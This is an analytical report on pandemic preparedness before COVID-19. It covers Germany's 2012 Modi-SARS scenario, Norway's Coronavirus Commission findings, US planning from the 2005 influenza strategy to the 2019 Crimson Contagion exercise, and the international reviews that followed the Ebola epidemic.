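Modi-SARS was therefore far deadlier than the virus that causes COVID-19, which killed about 1% of the people it infected. The institute also left age out of its model, though it noted that SARS was much more dangerous to older patients. The scenario's most important error for planning was to assume very little silent spread. Almost everyone who caught Modi-SARS would become ill, and patients would be infectious for only about a tenth of a day before their symptoms began. Planners who relied on the scenario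 would have looked for sick people and missed many of those who spread COVID-19.

The German analysis was better than the British influenza entries in one respect, because it estimated what countermeasures could achieve. They would delay the first peak from about day 170 to day 300 and reduce it by two thirds. The agencies pointed out that the authorities could use this time to produce and distribute protective equipment and explain how to wear it. But even with the measures, each patient would infect more than one other person, so the epidemic would grow until enough people were immune. Like the British, the German planners did not model an attempt to make infections fall.

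### The shortages and the likelihood rating

In the scenario, more than 4 million people would need hospital treatment during the first wave. Germany had about 500,000 hospital beds, and other patients already occupied some of them. The agencies expected medical care to collapse nationwide, and most patients would have to stay at home. Doctors would have to decide whom to admit, with no guidelines for a pandemic on this scale. The agencies recommended settling how to make those decisions before a crisis.

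The German scenario also included shortages of medicines, medical devices, protective equipment and disinfectant, because hospitals, surgeries and public authorities kept small stocks and relied on quick deliveries, and manufacturers would be unable to meet the sudden demand. Local health offices might have too many cases to trace contacts. In the scenario, laboratories would still be able to work, so it gave nobody a reason to expand testing.

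The agencies correctly predicted that contradictory statements from different authorities would undermine trust, and that people would relax their precautions when cases fell, causing cases to rise again.

They rated the scenario as "conditionally likely", the middle of five classes, meaning an event that occurs once in 100 to 1,000 years. This is a chance of 0.1 to 1% a year. Over ten years, it gives

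1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

at the lower end and

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

at the upper end. The upper end is about the same as the British estimate for a severe influenza pandemic. However, a minister who reads "once in 100 to 1,000 years" may not realise that it allows for a one in ten chance within a decade.

The rating was reasonable for a virus that kills a tenth of its patients, but it applied only to that virus. A milder coronavirus pandemic was more likely and would have been easier to plan for. No hospital system can make room for eight times its capacity, and an official who reads such a figure may conclude that preparation is hopeless, though stockpiling masks is a much smaller task. The German government acknowledged in the report that analysing several versions of each hazard would be advisable, because other pathogens would produce different results.

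### Who was supposed to act

The German agencies repeatedly wrote that their analysis was only a first step. Politicians and senior officials then had to evaluate the risk, which meant setting targets for protection, deciding how much risk to accept and choosing measures. Federal officials had shared the scenario with the states' disaster authorities while still working on it. They also informed the state health authorities through a joint working group on infectious disease, so the warning reached the officials responsible for acting on it.

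In 2020 the television programme *Frontal21* described the analysis as a blueprint of the COVID-19 crisis, and members of parliament from the Left party asked the federal government what it had done in response to the analysis. The government replied in July that under the constitution the states were responsible for disaster protection and for preparing the health system for a pandemic, while its own duty to protect civilians was limited to war and military tension. It said it had no power to supervise the states and did not know whether any of them had evaluated the risk or taken measures because of the analysis. The Bundestag's interior committee had put the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and dealt with it on 17 June.

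The clearest result the government could name was an April 2017 law on food supplies in a crisis, which drew partly on the analysis. Federal ministries also helped write the 2017 National Pandemic Plan. But that plan was about influenza, and the states did not have to report to the federal government on how they carried it out. The government said the plan's measures had still been the basis of its response to COVID-19.

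The members of parliament also asked about stocks of masks, disinfectant, medicines and ventilators. The government referred them to its answer about the states and named no stock built up because of the scenario. The members cited an industry association, which had said that the analysis never reached the makers of disinfectant. The government replied that the report was public and that any business could have read it. Jens Spahn, the health minister, had said on 28 January 2020 that the danger to Germans was low. The government said that he had been able to read the report as a member of the Bundestag in 2013, "like the general public".

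These answers show that publishing a risk analysis achieves little by itself. Manufacturers have no reason to search parliamentary papers for a risk that the government has not raised with them. Even direct warnings to the government could go unanswered. On 5 February 2020 Achim Theiler, who ran a hygiene products company, sent Spahn an open letter warning that buyers were purchasing masks in bulk. The government said it did not generally answer open letters, though the health ministry did discuss supplies with the states, hospitals and manufacturers on 14 February.

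The constitutional argument is legally correct but incomplete. In the 2012 report, the federal government wrote that a strict division of responsibilities was inadequate for dangers of national importance, as federal and state interior ministers had agreed ten years earlier. Its steering committee was also responsible for assessing the results to determine what action was needed, but the 2020 answer includes no conclusion from the committee. Some states may have prepared without telling the federal government, so the answer shows only that the government had not found out whether they had.

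The government also argued that a risk analysis does not necessarily identify measures that anyone must take. This was true, but only because a political evaluation was supposed to identify them, and the government could not point to one. Finally, it argued that Modi-SARS differed substantially from the virus that caused COVID-19. The difference in lethality was large, but it hardly affects the case for a stockpile, because hospitals need masks whether a virus kills 1% of patients or 10%.

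The government still knew about the earlier work. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2017* (2019), which it sent to parliament eight months before the outbreak in Wuhan, reviews the analyses completed by then.

In the first months of COVID-19, Germany avoided the hospital collapse described in the 2012 scenario. In mid-July 2020, 37% of its intensive care beds were free. The government attributed this to slowing the virus and expanding capacity during the pandemic, and did not credit the 2012 analysis.

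### Norway's warnings and the Coronavirus Commission

Norway has no federal states but also failed to prepare, so divided responsibility cannot explain every case of inaction. The Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB), which is responsible for keeping an overview of risks to Norwegian society, has published analyses of possible disasters since 2011. Its *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios 2019* covers natural events, major accidents and deliberate acts that the country should be ready to face. Utne and Rausand write in *Risikoanalyse av pandemier*, the slides for a chapter of their risk analysis textbook, that DSB regularly named a pandemic among the highest-risk scenarios.

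In April 2020 the Norwegian government appointed a commission, led by Stener Kvinnsland, to examine its handling of COVID-19. In its first report a year later, *Myndighetenes håndtering av koronapandemien* (Koronakommisjonen, 2021), the commission found that the authorities had known a pandemic was the most likely national crisis and the one that would have the worst consequences, but were still not prepared. The commission called this "a serious failure" in its press release (Koronakommisjonen, 2021). Kvinnsland summarised the finding as "informed, but not prepared" in *Stener Kvinnslands presentasjon 14. april 2021* (Kvinnsland, 2021).

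Norway's plans had the same gap as the British and German ones. Kvinnsland reported that they had never included reducing infections and then keeping them low through months of testing, isolation, contact tracing and quarantine. In 2020 this work fell largely to the municipalities, which did not receive the support they needed. For a long time, they learned from the government's press conferences what they had to do immediately. The government also prioritized hospitals when it distributed protective equipment.

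The national health bodies had not settled their roles either. The health ministry had asked the Directorate of Health to coordinate the health sector, but did much of the coordination itself. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health went beyond its role of supplying expert knowledge. The ministry did not clarify who was responsible for what until 11 December 2020, although Koronakommisjonen found that the three bodies had worked well together in the meantime.

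### How Norway fared

Koronakommisjonen nevertheless judged Norway's overall response good in *Kommisjonens hovedbudskap* (2021), a summary of its main findings. The commission placed Norway among the European countries with the lowest mortality and the least economic damage. This ranking covers only the first year and is not an estimate of excess deaths.

The commission credited the authorities with adapting quickly and making decisions that proved crucial. It added that they could not have succeeded without public support for the restrictions, and that Norwegians' trust in one another and in the authorities had left the country well equipped for the crisis. In its second report, Koronakommisjonen (2022) again found that the authorities had been unprepared for a pandemic of this size and length. It also found that hospitals had not been ready enough to receive intensive care patients, but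 wrote that structural, economic and cultural features had made the country robust.

Norsk Sykepleierforbund (2021), the Norwegian nurses' union, wrote that much had gone well "in spite of" the country's preparations, and that only chance had prevented the shortages of equipment and staff from doing more harm. The union had an interest in better-equipped hospitals, but the commission's findings support its account of the preparations. It is harder to establish how much depended on luck.

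Bretthauer and colleagues raised a different objection in a response published on the website of the University of Oslo's medical faculty. They argued that the commission had presented Norway's response as an example for future crises without systematically comparing it with alternatives, such as following the existing pandemic plans. The objection is fair, because low mortality alone does not show which decisions caused it or whether less burdensome ones would have worked as well. But it does not weaken the finding that Norway was unprepared for the strategy it adopted.

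Norway's experience therefore shows that poor preparation does not necessarily lead to high mortality, but it is not evidence that preparation is useless. A country with the same trust and wealth, and with trained contact tracers and enough protective equipment, might have had even fewer deaths or needed milder restrictions. Germany's experience shows that thinking of the right pathogen does not ensure that officials prepare for it. Its planners chose a coronavirus and foresaw the shortage of masks, yet the federal government could not identify any masks bought as a result.

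## US pandemic planning from the 2005 strategy to Crimson Contagion

American officials had set budgets and deadlines for their pandemic plans several years before the German analysis. On 1 November 2005, President George W. Bush announced the *National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza* and asked Congress for $7.1 billion to carry it out.

The immediate cause of the strategy was H5N1, an avian influenza virus that was spreading through poultry and wild birds in Asia and had recently reached Europe. It rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it died. According to Time's *Bush v. Bird Flu*, Bush's Homeland Security Council already had a special assistant for biological defence, Rajeev Venkayya, who briefed reporters on the strategy.

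### What the $7.1 billion was for

The White House (2005) asked for $6.242 billion, about 87% of its pandemic funding request, to stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs and to develop better ways of making vaccines. It asked for another $644 million, or 9%, to prepare the federal agencies, states and local communities that would have to run the response, and $251 million to detect and contain outbreaks abroad.

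The largest single item in the White House's *Safeguarding America Against Pandemic Influenza* (2005) was $2.8 billion to speed up the development of cell-culture technology. Manufacturers grew most influenza vaccine in hens' eggs, which they had to order months ahead. Using cells grown in tanks instead would let them expand production faster. Another $800 million was for new treatments.

The administration wanted manufacturers to be able to produce enough pandemic vaccine for the whole population within six months, and the country to hold enough antivirals for a quarter of its people. It set no numerical target for masks. Yet Bush said in his speech that a pandemic would probably cause shortages of hospital beds, respirators, masks and protective equipment, and that the government was storing critical supplies in the Strategic National Stockpile, as CIDRAP's *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare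 for flu pandemic* reported.

Congress provided about $6.1 billion in two emergency laws over the following eight months. It also protected vaccine makers from lawsuits. Bush had requested this protection because only one company still made influenza vaccine in the United States. The White House had classified the whole request as emergency spending, so the funding could arrive quickly but would not recur each year to replace expired drugs or supplies that hospitals used.

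### The 2006 plan and its 324 actions

The Homeland Security Council's *National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Implementation Plan* (2006) divided the work among federal departments. Its planning figures came from the three pandemics of the twentieth century, in each of which about 30% of people fell ill and between 0.2% and 2% of those died. For a population of about 300 million, this gives

300 million × 0.3 × 0.002 = 180,000

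and

300 million × 0.3 × 0.02 = 1.8 million

deaths, which the planners rounded to between 200,000 and 2 million. The range made it clear that the government had to prepare for pandemics of very different severity.

The plan contained 324 actions, each with a deadline and a measure of success, which was a stricter arrangement than the British or German governments had. About two thirds of the actions were due within a year. In July 2007, the Homeland Security Council's progress report, *National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Implementation Plan* (2007), reported that nearly 90% of these, or about 190, were complete.

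Physical stocks are a better measure of preparedness than plans, guidance and meetings. By June 2007 the national stockpile held more than 35 million courses of antivirals and the states held another 13 million, together enough to treat about 16% of the population. The target was 25%. The government also had enough H5N1 vaccine for about 6 million people and planned to buy enough for 20 million. Officials called this a pre-pandemic vaccine because it had to be made before anyone knew exactly which strain would spread.

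The council wrote that the government still needed real-time disease surveillance to avoid being "blind" in the next pandemic, and that it had to speed up work on rapid tests. It also noted that many hospitals were already full or nearly full and that health workers needed protective equipment. All of these were still problems in early 2020.

Federal officials also expected states and communities to rely mainly on their own resources, as CIDRAP (2006) reported when the plan came out. This was realistic, because a pandemic would strike everywhere at once and no region could spare help for another. It also made readiness depend on thousands of local health departments and hospitals, to which the federal deadlines did not apply.

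### The law that created BARDA

On 19 December 2006 Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which authorised spending on public health emergencies until 2011. Influenza and the failed response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 both motivated the law. In *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*, the Congressional Research Service describes the law's most lasting product, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that supports and oversees the late-stage development of vaccines and drugs.

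BARDA pays for the large trials and factory needed to turn a promising vaccine into a finished product, which officials can then buy for the stockpile. A university or small company can discover such a vaccine with research grants, but few companies will pay for the later stages when the disease may never appear and the government would be almost the only customer.

The same law created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) to lead the department's work on emergencies. Authorising a programme does not fund it, so Congress still had to decide each year how much money these offices would receive.

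### The 2007 guidance on closing schools and staying home

Planners knew that a vaccine matched to the new virus would arrive months after the pandemic began, so for those months they turned to non-pharmaceutical interventions. The CDC's *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (February 2007) recommended what its subtitle called "Early, Targeted, Layered Use" of these interventions. "Layered" meant using several measures at once, each of which would prevent only some infections.

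According to the federal summary *Pandemic Influenza Mitigation*, the measures included closing schools, cancelling public gatherings, working from home, and asking the sick and their households to stay home. Mathematical models and studies of American cities during the 1918 pandemic suggested that such measures could slow an epidemic if officials began them early and kept them in place. The CDC illustrated the aim with a graph of a tall, early peak of cases and a lower, later one, an idea that became familiar in 2020 as "flattening the curve".

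The CDC tied its advice to a Pandemic Severity Index based on the case fatality ratio. CIDRAP's *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* provides the first two columns below and the placings of the 1918, 1957 and 1968 pandemics. The other two placings follow from the fatality ratios.

| Category | Case fatality ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Swine flu, 2009 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.5% | 1957 and 1968 |
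| 3 | 0.5–1% | The 2019 exercise scenario described below |
| 4 | 1–2% | None of the pandemics considered here |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1918 |

For the top two categories, the CDC advised closing schools for up to twelve weeks, and for categories 2 and 3 it suggested considering closures of up to four weeks. The index was weak because officials would have to choose a category in the first weeks, when doctors have counted the sickest patients but missed many mild cases. The true infection fatality ratio of COVID-19 was on the border between categories 3 and 4, but nobody could have known this in February 2020. According to the CDC archive, the agency replaced the guidance in 2017. By then it was using a framework that scored how easily a virus spreads as well as how severe the disease is.

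Some specialists opposed the whole approach. In 2006 Thomas Inglesby, two colleagues, and Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, argued that there was little evidence for quarantine or long school closures and that these measures could do serious social harm. They preferred to keep normal life going as far as possible, an approach Britain also took in its 2011 strategy. In its 2007 progress report, the council acknowledged some of these concerns, writing that the measures would be hard to carry out and would have adverse consequences that the government still needed to reduce.

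The American guidance gave officials a published list of measures with advice on when to use them, which British ministers lacked in March 2020. But it was designed to slow an influenza pandemic. Like the British, German and Norwegian plans, it did not describe how to use mass testing and contact tracing to make infections fall and keep them low.

### Masks that nobody replaced

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was the first large test of the stockpile. Federal officials sent the states about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles, along with antivirals and other supplies. Later administrations never rebuilt the stock of respirators. In March 2020 HHS said it had about 12 million that were still in date, and estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in a year of severe pandemic. The stock would have covered

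12 million ÷ 3.5 billion ≈ 0.3%

of that demand, or a little over a day.

The emergency money for influenza had run out, and the stockpile's managers had to choose what to buy from a limited yearly budget. They gave priority to drugs and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and similar threats because hardly anyone except the government buys smallpox vaccine, whereas hospitals buy masks every day and factories make them all the time. The government can order more masks from suppliers elsewhere in an ordinary disaster, but not in a pandemic, when every country orders at once. Bush had more or less foreseen this problem in 2005.

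Both parties share responsibility for not restoring the stockpile. Barack Obama's administration had more than seven years after swine flu to do it, Donald Trump's had three, and Congress set the budget throughout.

### The 2016 playbook

After the West African Ebola epidemic, Obama's National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page guide for their successors, the *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats and Biological Incidents*. It consisted largely of questions White House officials should ask at each stage of an outbreak, along with the decisions that depended on the answers and the agencies responsible. One question was whether health workers had enough protective equipment. The playbook listed novel coronaviruses among the pathogens that might need a White House response.

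The news site Politico published the playbook in March 2020 and reported that Trump's staff had not used it. A National Security Council official replied that the document was out of date and that newer biodefence policies had replaced it. By then, federal agencies had issued an annex on biological incidents in January 2017 and a revised *Pandemic Crisis Action Plan* in January 2018, and the administration had published a national biodefence strategy in September 2018.

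The reply is weaker because the new plans did not cover the same questions. When officials tested the 2017 and 2018 plans in the exercise described below, they found that neither explained how the government should organise itself with the health department in charge. Following the playbook would not have produced masks, but it could have prompted someone to count them in January 2020 instead of March.

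### Was the White House pandemic office abolished or merged?

Obama's staff had also set up a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense within the National Security Council. Its main job was to watch for epidemics and coordinate the government's response. In May 2018 the national security adviser, John Bolton, reorganised the council and moved the directorate's work into a larger directorate for counterproliferation and biodefence. Timothy Ziemer, the admiral who had led the global health directorate, left the White House.

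In the Washington Post in March 2020, two former heads of these offices disagreed about the change. Beth Cameron, who had run the original directorate under Obama, wrote that Trump had closed it. She argued that this had left the country without an official responsible for anticipating outbreaks, coordinating agencies and pressing for early action, and had contributed to the slow federal response. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, denied that anyone had dissolved the office; specialists in biodefence had stayed on. He argued that the council had grown too large, that work on arms control, weapons terrorism and biodefence overlapped, and that combining the staffs had made them more effective.

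Morrison and Cameron agreed on most of the facts. The separate directorate ended, some of its staff and all of its formal duties continued, and no one of equal rank who worked only on disease replaced its leader. Morrison is right that "abolished" overstates this, but Cameron's point about attention still holds, because a senior director who must also follow nuclear weapons and arms treaties will have less time for a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

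It is much harder to say how much difference this made in 2020. The council's staff took part in the largest federal pandemic exercise the following year, so the White House was still involved in pandemic planning after the reorganisation. Confusion about who would lead a response also long predated the directorate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had called for clearer federal leadership in *Influenza Pandemic* (2007), when the health and homeland security departments shared that role. In testimony on the same work, GAO recommended that the two departments test their arrangements in rigorous exercises.

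### Crimson Contagion

HHS ran such an exercise twelve years later, in a series of four events in 2019 called Crimson Contagion. HHS officials discussed their own plans on 23 and 24 January, Chicago and Illinois joined a tabletop exercise on 10 April, and federal agencies met the participating states for a seminar on 14 and 15 May. The main event, from 13 to 16 August, was a functional exercise, in which people do their real jobs from their usual operations centres while organisers send them news of an imaginary emergency.

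Crimson Contagion was closer in scale to the British Cygnus exercise than to Alice. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), participants included 12 states, 19 federal bodies, 87 hospitals, 74 local or regional health bodies, 15 Native American nations and pueblos, and more than 100 private health organisations.

In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9, another avian influenza virus, and fly home with it from Lhasa and other cities. The first American case is in Chicago. The virus passes easily from person to person. The H7N9 vaccine in the national stockpile does not match the new strain but can serve as a priming dose. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital treatment and 586,000 to die.

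These figures imply that 7% of the sick would go to hospital and

586,000 ÷ 110 million ≈ 0.5%

would die. The scenario was therefore milder than 1918 and more severe than 1957 or 1968. The United States passed 586,000 recorded COVID-19 deaths in May 2021, about sixteen months after its first case, and later recorded more than 1.1 million.

The August exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first American case. Cygnus began at almost the same point, in the seventh week, so both exercises missed the early stage. For COVID-19, day 47 was 8 March 2020, when the virus had already been spreading undetected in several American cities. Participants in Crimson Contagion practised decisions about scarce supplies and school closures, but not how to find the first chains of infection. The organisers mention diagnostic tests mainly as another item that might run short. They did not rehearse a failure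 like that of February 2020, when the CDC's test kits proved faulty and laboratories lost several weeks.

### Nobody was sure who was in charge

Federal plans named HHS as the lead agency in a pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the response to hurricanes and earthquakes, was to coordinate support. Some participants thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led only the medical response and FEMA dealt with the wider consequences. During the exercise, participants followed the second interpretation.

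As a result, two agencies did overlapping work. Each sent the White House its own briefings, with different information, and officials there did not know which to rely on. HHS and FEMA also used separate computer systems, so staff had to copy each request by hand from one to the other and then copy the answer back. States did not know whether to ask ASPR or the CDC for help, and some of their questions went unanswered for the whole exercise.

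This stemmed from a gap in the law. A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department other than Homeland Security to lead the response to an unusual emergency, but did not give it the power to assign work to other departments or the money to pay them. HHS could ask other agencies for help but had no funds to reimburse them. The directive also contradicted an older one that put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of domestic emergencies.

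The confusion recurred in 2020. HHS led at first, Vice President Mike Pence took over a White House task force in late February, and Trump gave FEMA the main operational role in mid-March. The choice was reasonable because FEMA had the regional offices and legal powers that HHS lacked. But it reversed the arrangement officials had practised seven months earlier, just as cases were rising fastest.

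### Money and the disaster law

Disaster money usually comes from a fund that FEMA controls under the Stafford Act. The act's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics. The act also allows weaker emergency declarations, but presidents had used these for a disease only in 2000, for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey. HHS thought that a nationwide declaration was unlikely and that even with one, the fund could not pay for vaccines.

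Participants estimated that making vaccines would cost $6.2 billion, with several billion more needed for antivirals, protective equipment and syringes. HHS recommended a permanent reserve of $10 billion for medical supplies against a new virus. Without it, the department would have to ask Congress for money, which could take two months or more. That delay would lead to more deaths because vaccine production would start later and other countries would buy the available masks first.

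This proved partly too pessimistic. On 13 March 2020 Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, and he later approved major disaster declarations for every state. Congress passed a first package of $8.3 billion less than two weeks after the White House asked for money. The longer delay came before that request, made on 24 February, almost five weeks after the first American case. With a reserve, HHS could have placed orders in January without waiting for the president's budget office to agree that there was an emergency, though the department would still have had to decide to spend the money.

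### Supplies that the country could not make

HHS found that the United States could not make enough vaccine, drugs, protective equipment, needles or syringes for a severe pandemic, and in some cases lacked the raw materials. The country could not count on imports, because foreign factories would be overwhelmed too and governments would keep supplies for their own people.

The wording of this finding changed between drafts. In October 2019, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* stated that supply and production "cannot meet" worldwide demand. The final version, from January 2020, has "may not meet" in its summary but still has "cannot" in its detailed section. Someone who read only the summary would have got a milder message than the evidence supported.

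The government had one strong tool, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows it to require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. Participants did not know whether or how they could use it in a pandemic. Even the final report is inconsistent, listing the response to an influenza pandemic among the activities the law covers in one passage and stating in another that the law does not explicitly include health care resources. The department's lawyers might have settled this within a few hours in the autumn of 2019. Trump invoked the act for medical supplies on 18 March 2020 and first used it to compel a company nine days later, when he ordered General Motors to make ventilators.

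The exercise also exposed a dispute about who owned the stockpile. One state, expecting a sharp rise in cases, asked for its full allocation of ventilators and vaccine. ASPR refused after making its own estimate of the state's needs. State officials were surprised because they believed the supplies were already theirs. In spring 2020, governors and the White House had much the same argument in public, while states and hospitals bid against one another for masks.

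### Six weeks without school

In the exercise's scenario, the CDC had already advised states with cases to delay opening their schools by two weeks. During the exercise, the agency extended the delay to six weeks. Local districts had the final say and made different decisions, which confused those who had to explain the policy to parents.

Several states realised that closing schools was much more complicated than they had thought. Chicago's health department roughly estimated the economic cost to the city at $40 million a week, or about $240 million for six weeks. For some children, school was the only place to get a hot meal. State officials were less willing to follow the CDC's advice before they knew that federal disaster money would arrive.

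They anticipated the complications of school closures but greatly underestimated how long closures would last. By late March 2020 virtually every public school in the country had closed, in most places before anyone had settled the questions about money and meals. Many districts did not fully reopen for a year or more. Nobody in the exercise had to plan for lost learning on that scale or how to decide when to reopen.

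Working from home caused similar trouble. Agencies found that they had too few laptops, that their networks could not carry so many users and that their emergency plans assumed a much shorter disruption. Some of these problems could be fixed quickly. In one successful test, 24 of the 29 agencies invited to a White House policy meeting joined remotely, without serious technical problems.

### Too late to act on

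Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who directed the exercise, signed his covering letter on 9 December 2019, asking the participants to write their solutions into policies and plans. HHS completed the document in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19.

Five months is a normal time to write up an exercise of this size, and no department could have built a mask industry between August and January. Crimson Contagion is better seen as evidence that the main weaknesses had lasted for more than a decade than as a warning that arrived just too late. Bush had predicted the shortage of masks in 2005, and in 2007 the Homeland Security Council had described poor surveillance and full hospitals, while GAO had questioned the leadership arrangements.

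In September 2019 Trump ordered agencies to modernise influenza vaccine production, including by moving away from egg-based methods. In effect, he was acknowledging that the programme Bush had started in 2005 with $2.8 billion was unfinished.

HHS restricted the final report to people with a need to know. The New York Times published the draft in March 2020, and HHS released the final version in September after a freedom of information request. Secrecy mattered less in the United States than in Britain, because states, hospitals and companies had taken part and knew the problems firsthand. But if the findings had been public in the autumn of 2019, members of Congress and journalists could have asked what HHS was doing about the finding that the country could not supply its own masks.

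### What the investment achieved

Vaccines were the clearest success of the preparations, although the connection is less direct than it looks. Bush's target was vaccine for everyone within six months. In 2009 the first doses of swine flu vaccine arrived about six months after scientists had identified the virus, but most came after the autumn wave had peaked. For COVID-19, regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and every American adult was eligible by April 2021. The COVID-19 vaccines missed Bush's target by a wide margin but were developed much faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease.

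BARDA already had experienced staff, relationships with manufacturers and a legal way to pay for factories before trials had finished. In April 2020 it committed up to $483 million to Moderna, whose work on a Zika vaccine it had previously funded. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that cause the body's cells to make a viral protein. Without BARDA, Congress could have provided the same money, but officials would have had to create an organisation to spend it.

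The science behind the COVID-19 vaccines owed less to the influenza programme. Research on SARS and MERS, funded largely by the National Institutes of Health, had shown how to stabilise the protein that most of them use. The military's research agency had supported Moderna since 2013. The antivirals and H5N1 vaccine in the stockpile did not work against a coronavirus. A Baltimore factory that the government had supported as emergency reserve capacity made COVID-19 vaccine, but its workers contaminated about 15 million doses in early 2021.

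American planners had done more than most before 2020. They had done best at tasks where the federal government could buy a product from a company, and worst where many public bodies had to keep staff, stocks and authority ready for years without using them. Nearly seven eighths of the money in the 2005 funding request was for buying products from companies.

### Federal arrangements in 2025 and 2026

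The 2006 law still provides the framework. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes that followed recent emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). Many of its provisions lapsed in September 2023 when Congress failed to agree on a third renewal. The offices stayed open because Congress can fund a programme whose authorisation has expired, but some of their special powers and exemptions became uncertain.

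ASPR, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, contains BARDA and has managed the national stockpile since taking it over from the CDC in 2018. The CDC remains responsible for surveillance and public health advice. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would move ASPR into the CDC. This would give HHS a single emergency health organisation and might reduce the confusion that states reported in Crimson Contagion, but FEMA would remain separate.

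In December 2022 Congress created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law, so that a president could not end it through an internal reorganisation as Bolton had done with the earlier directorate. Joe Biden opened the office in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired military doctor. The law could not make a president staff the office or listen to its advice, and after Trump returned in January 2025, his administration left it almost without staff. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned that July.

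Vaccine policy has changed more sharply. In May 2025 HHS cancelled its support for Moderna's vaccine against H5N1, the virus that had prompted the 2005 strategy and was spreading in American poultry and dairy cattle. In August it began to wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. Many vaccine scientists disputed this, and pointed out that manufacturers can redesign an mRNA vaccine for a new strain within weeks. The department chose instead to support whole-virus vaccines, which have a long record of use but usually take longer to produce.

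The United States also gave up part of its access to early information about outbreaks when its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. In 2006 and 2007, US officials had worked with the WHO to investigate H5N1 outbreaks on three continents, and they described this cooperation as a way to stop a pandemic at its source.

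## International warnings from the Ebola reviews to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board

The American withdrawal matters because the WHO runs the main system through which governments tell one another about outbreaks. The system is based on the International Health Regulations, a treaty that WHO members rewrote in 2005, after China concealed the early spread of SARS. The new version took effect in June 2007.

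### What the regulations require

The treaty requires governments to have laboratories, disease surveillance, trained staff and emergency plans, which officials call "core capacities". Governments had until June 2012 to build them, but many received extensions to 2014 and 2016.

The treaty also gives officials 48 hours to assess whether an urgent event has a serious effect on health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, or is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report even a single case of SARS, smallpox or a new human influenza. If the WHO learns of an outbreak from the press or other sources, it can ask the government about it, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

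The WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee of experts, decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Until 2025 this declaration was the only formal alarm in the treaty. After declaring an emergency, the Director-General makes recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

Nobody could force a government to do any of this. The treaty has no fines or sanctions, and a dispute between two countries goes to arbitration only if both agree. WHO staff cannot enter a country without its permission, and the organisation depends on funding from the governments it would have to criticise. Rich countries agreed to help poor ones pay for core capacities, but only "to the extent possible".

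### Four reviews of the Ebola epidemic

The WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency in August 2014, more than four months after doctors confirmed the virus in Guinea. By the end of 2016, experts had published more than 40 reviews of what went wrong. Moon, Leigh and colleagues compared seven of the broadest reviews in *Post-Ebola reforms* (January 2017) and checked what governments and agencies had done since. The table covers four of the seven.

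| Review and chair | Main demands | Position in January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO interim assessment panel, July 2015 (Barbara Stocking) | An emergency centre inside the WHO; more reliable funding; a yearly report on health security to the UN | The WHO had a new emergency programme and a contingency fund, which was less than a third full; no yearly report |
| Harvard and London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine panel, November 2015 (Peter Piot) | An independent commission to hold governments and agencies to account; more research funding; a more open WHO with fewer tasks | Donors had pledged $460 million to a new vaccine coalition; no commission and no major reform of the WHO as an institution |
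| US National Academy of Medicine commission, January 2016 (Peter Sands) | About $3.4 billion a year for core capacities and $1 billion for research; an independent review after two years | The United States and South Korea had made one-off pledges; the review was not yet due |
| UN high-level panel, January 2016 (Jakaya Kikwete) | Stronger national health systems; better coordination within the UN; a General Assembly council on health crises | The UN had a temporary task force, but no council |

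All seven groups of reviewers thought that poor compliance with the regulations had slowed the response to Ebola and that governments should not be left to grade themselves. The WHO partly met this demand in February 2016 by introducing the voluntary external inspections, and 34 countries had accepted one by the following January.

Progress was slowest where governments had to give up money or freedom of action. Only about a fifth of the WHO's budget came from compulsory dues. Donors gave the rest, usually for purposes they chose. In 2015 the members rejected a 5% increase in dues that would have raised the guaranteed share of the budget from about 20% to 21%. In the United States, party politics delayed funding for the Zika epidemic for seven months, and health officials had to use Ebola funds for the Zika response.

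The reviewers also wanted countries to share samples of dangerous viruses under agreed rules, which existed only for influenza. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, countries send virus samples to a WHO network, and companies that use them promise vaccine or other help in return. Several reviewers proposed extending the framework to other diseases. At the end of 2016 a committee convened by the WHO recommended against this, and nobody began negotiating an alternative.

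Moon and colleagues titled their assessment "ample analysis, inadequate action". Many of them had served on the panels whose advice they were following up, so they had reason to be impatient, but the figures on dues and the contingency fund support their conclusion.

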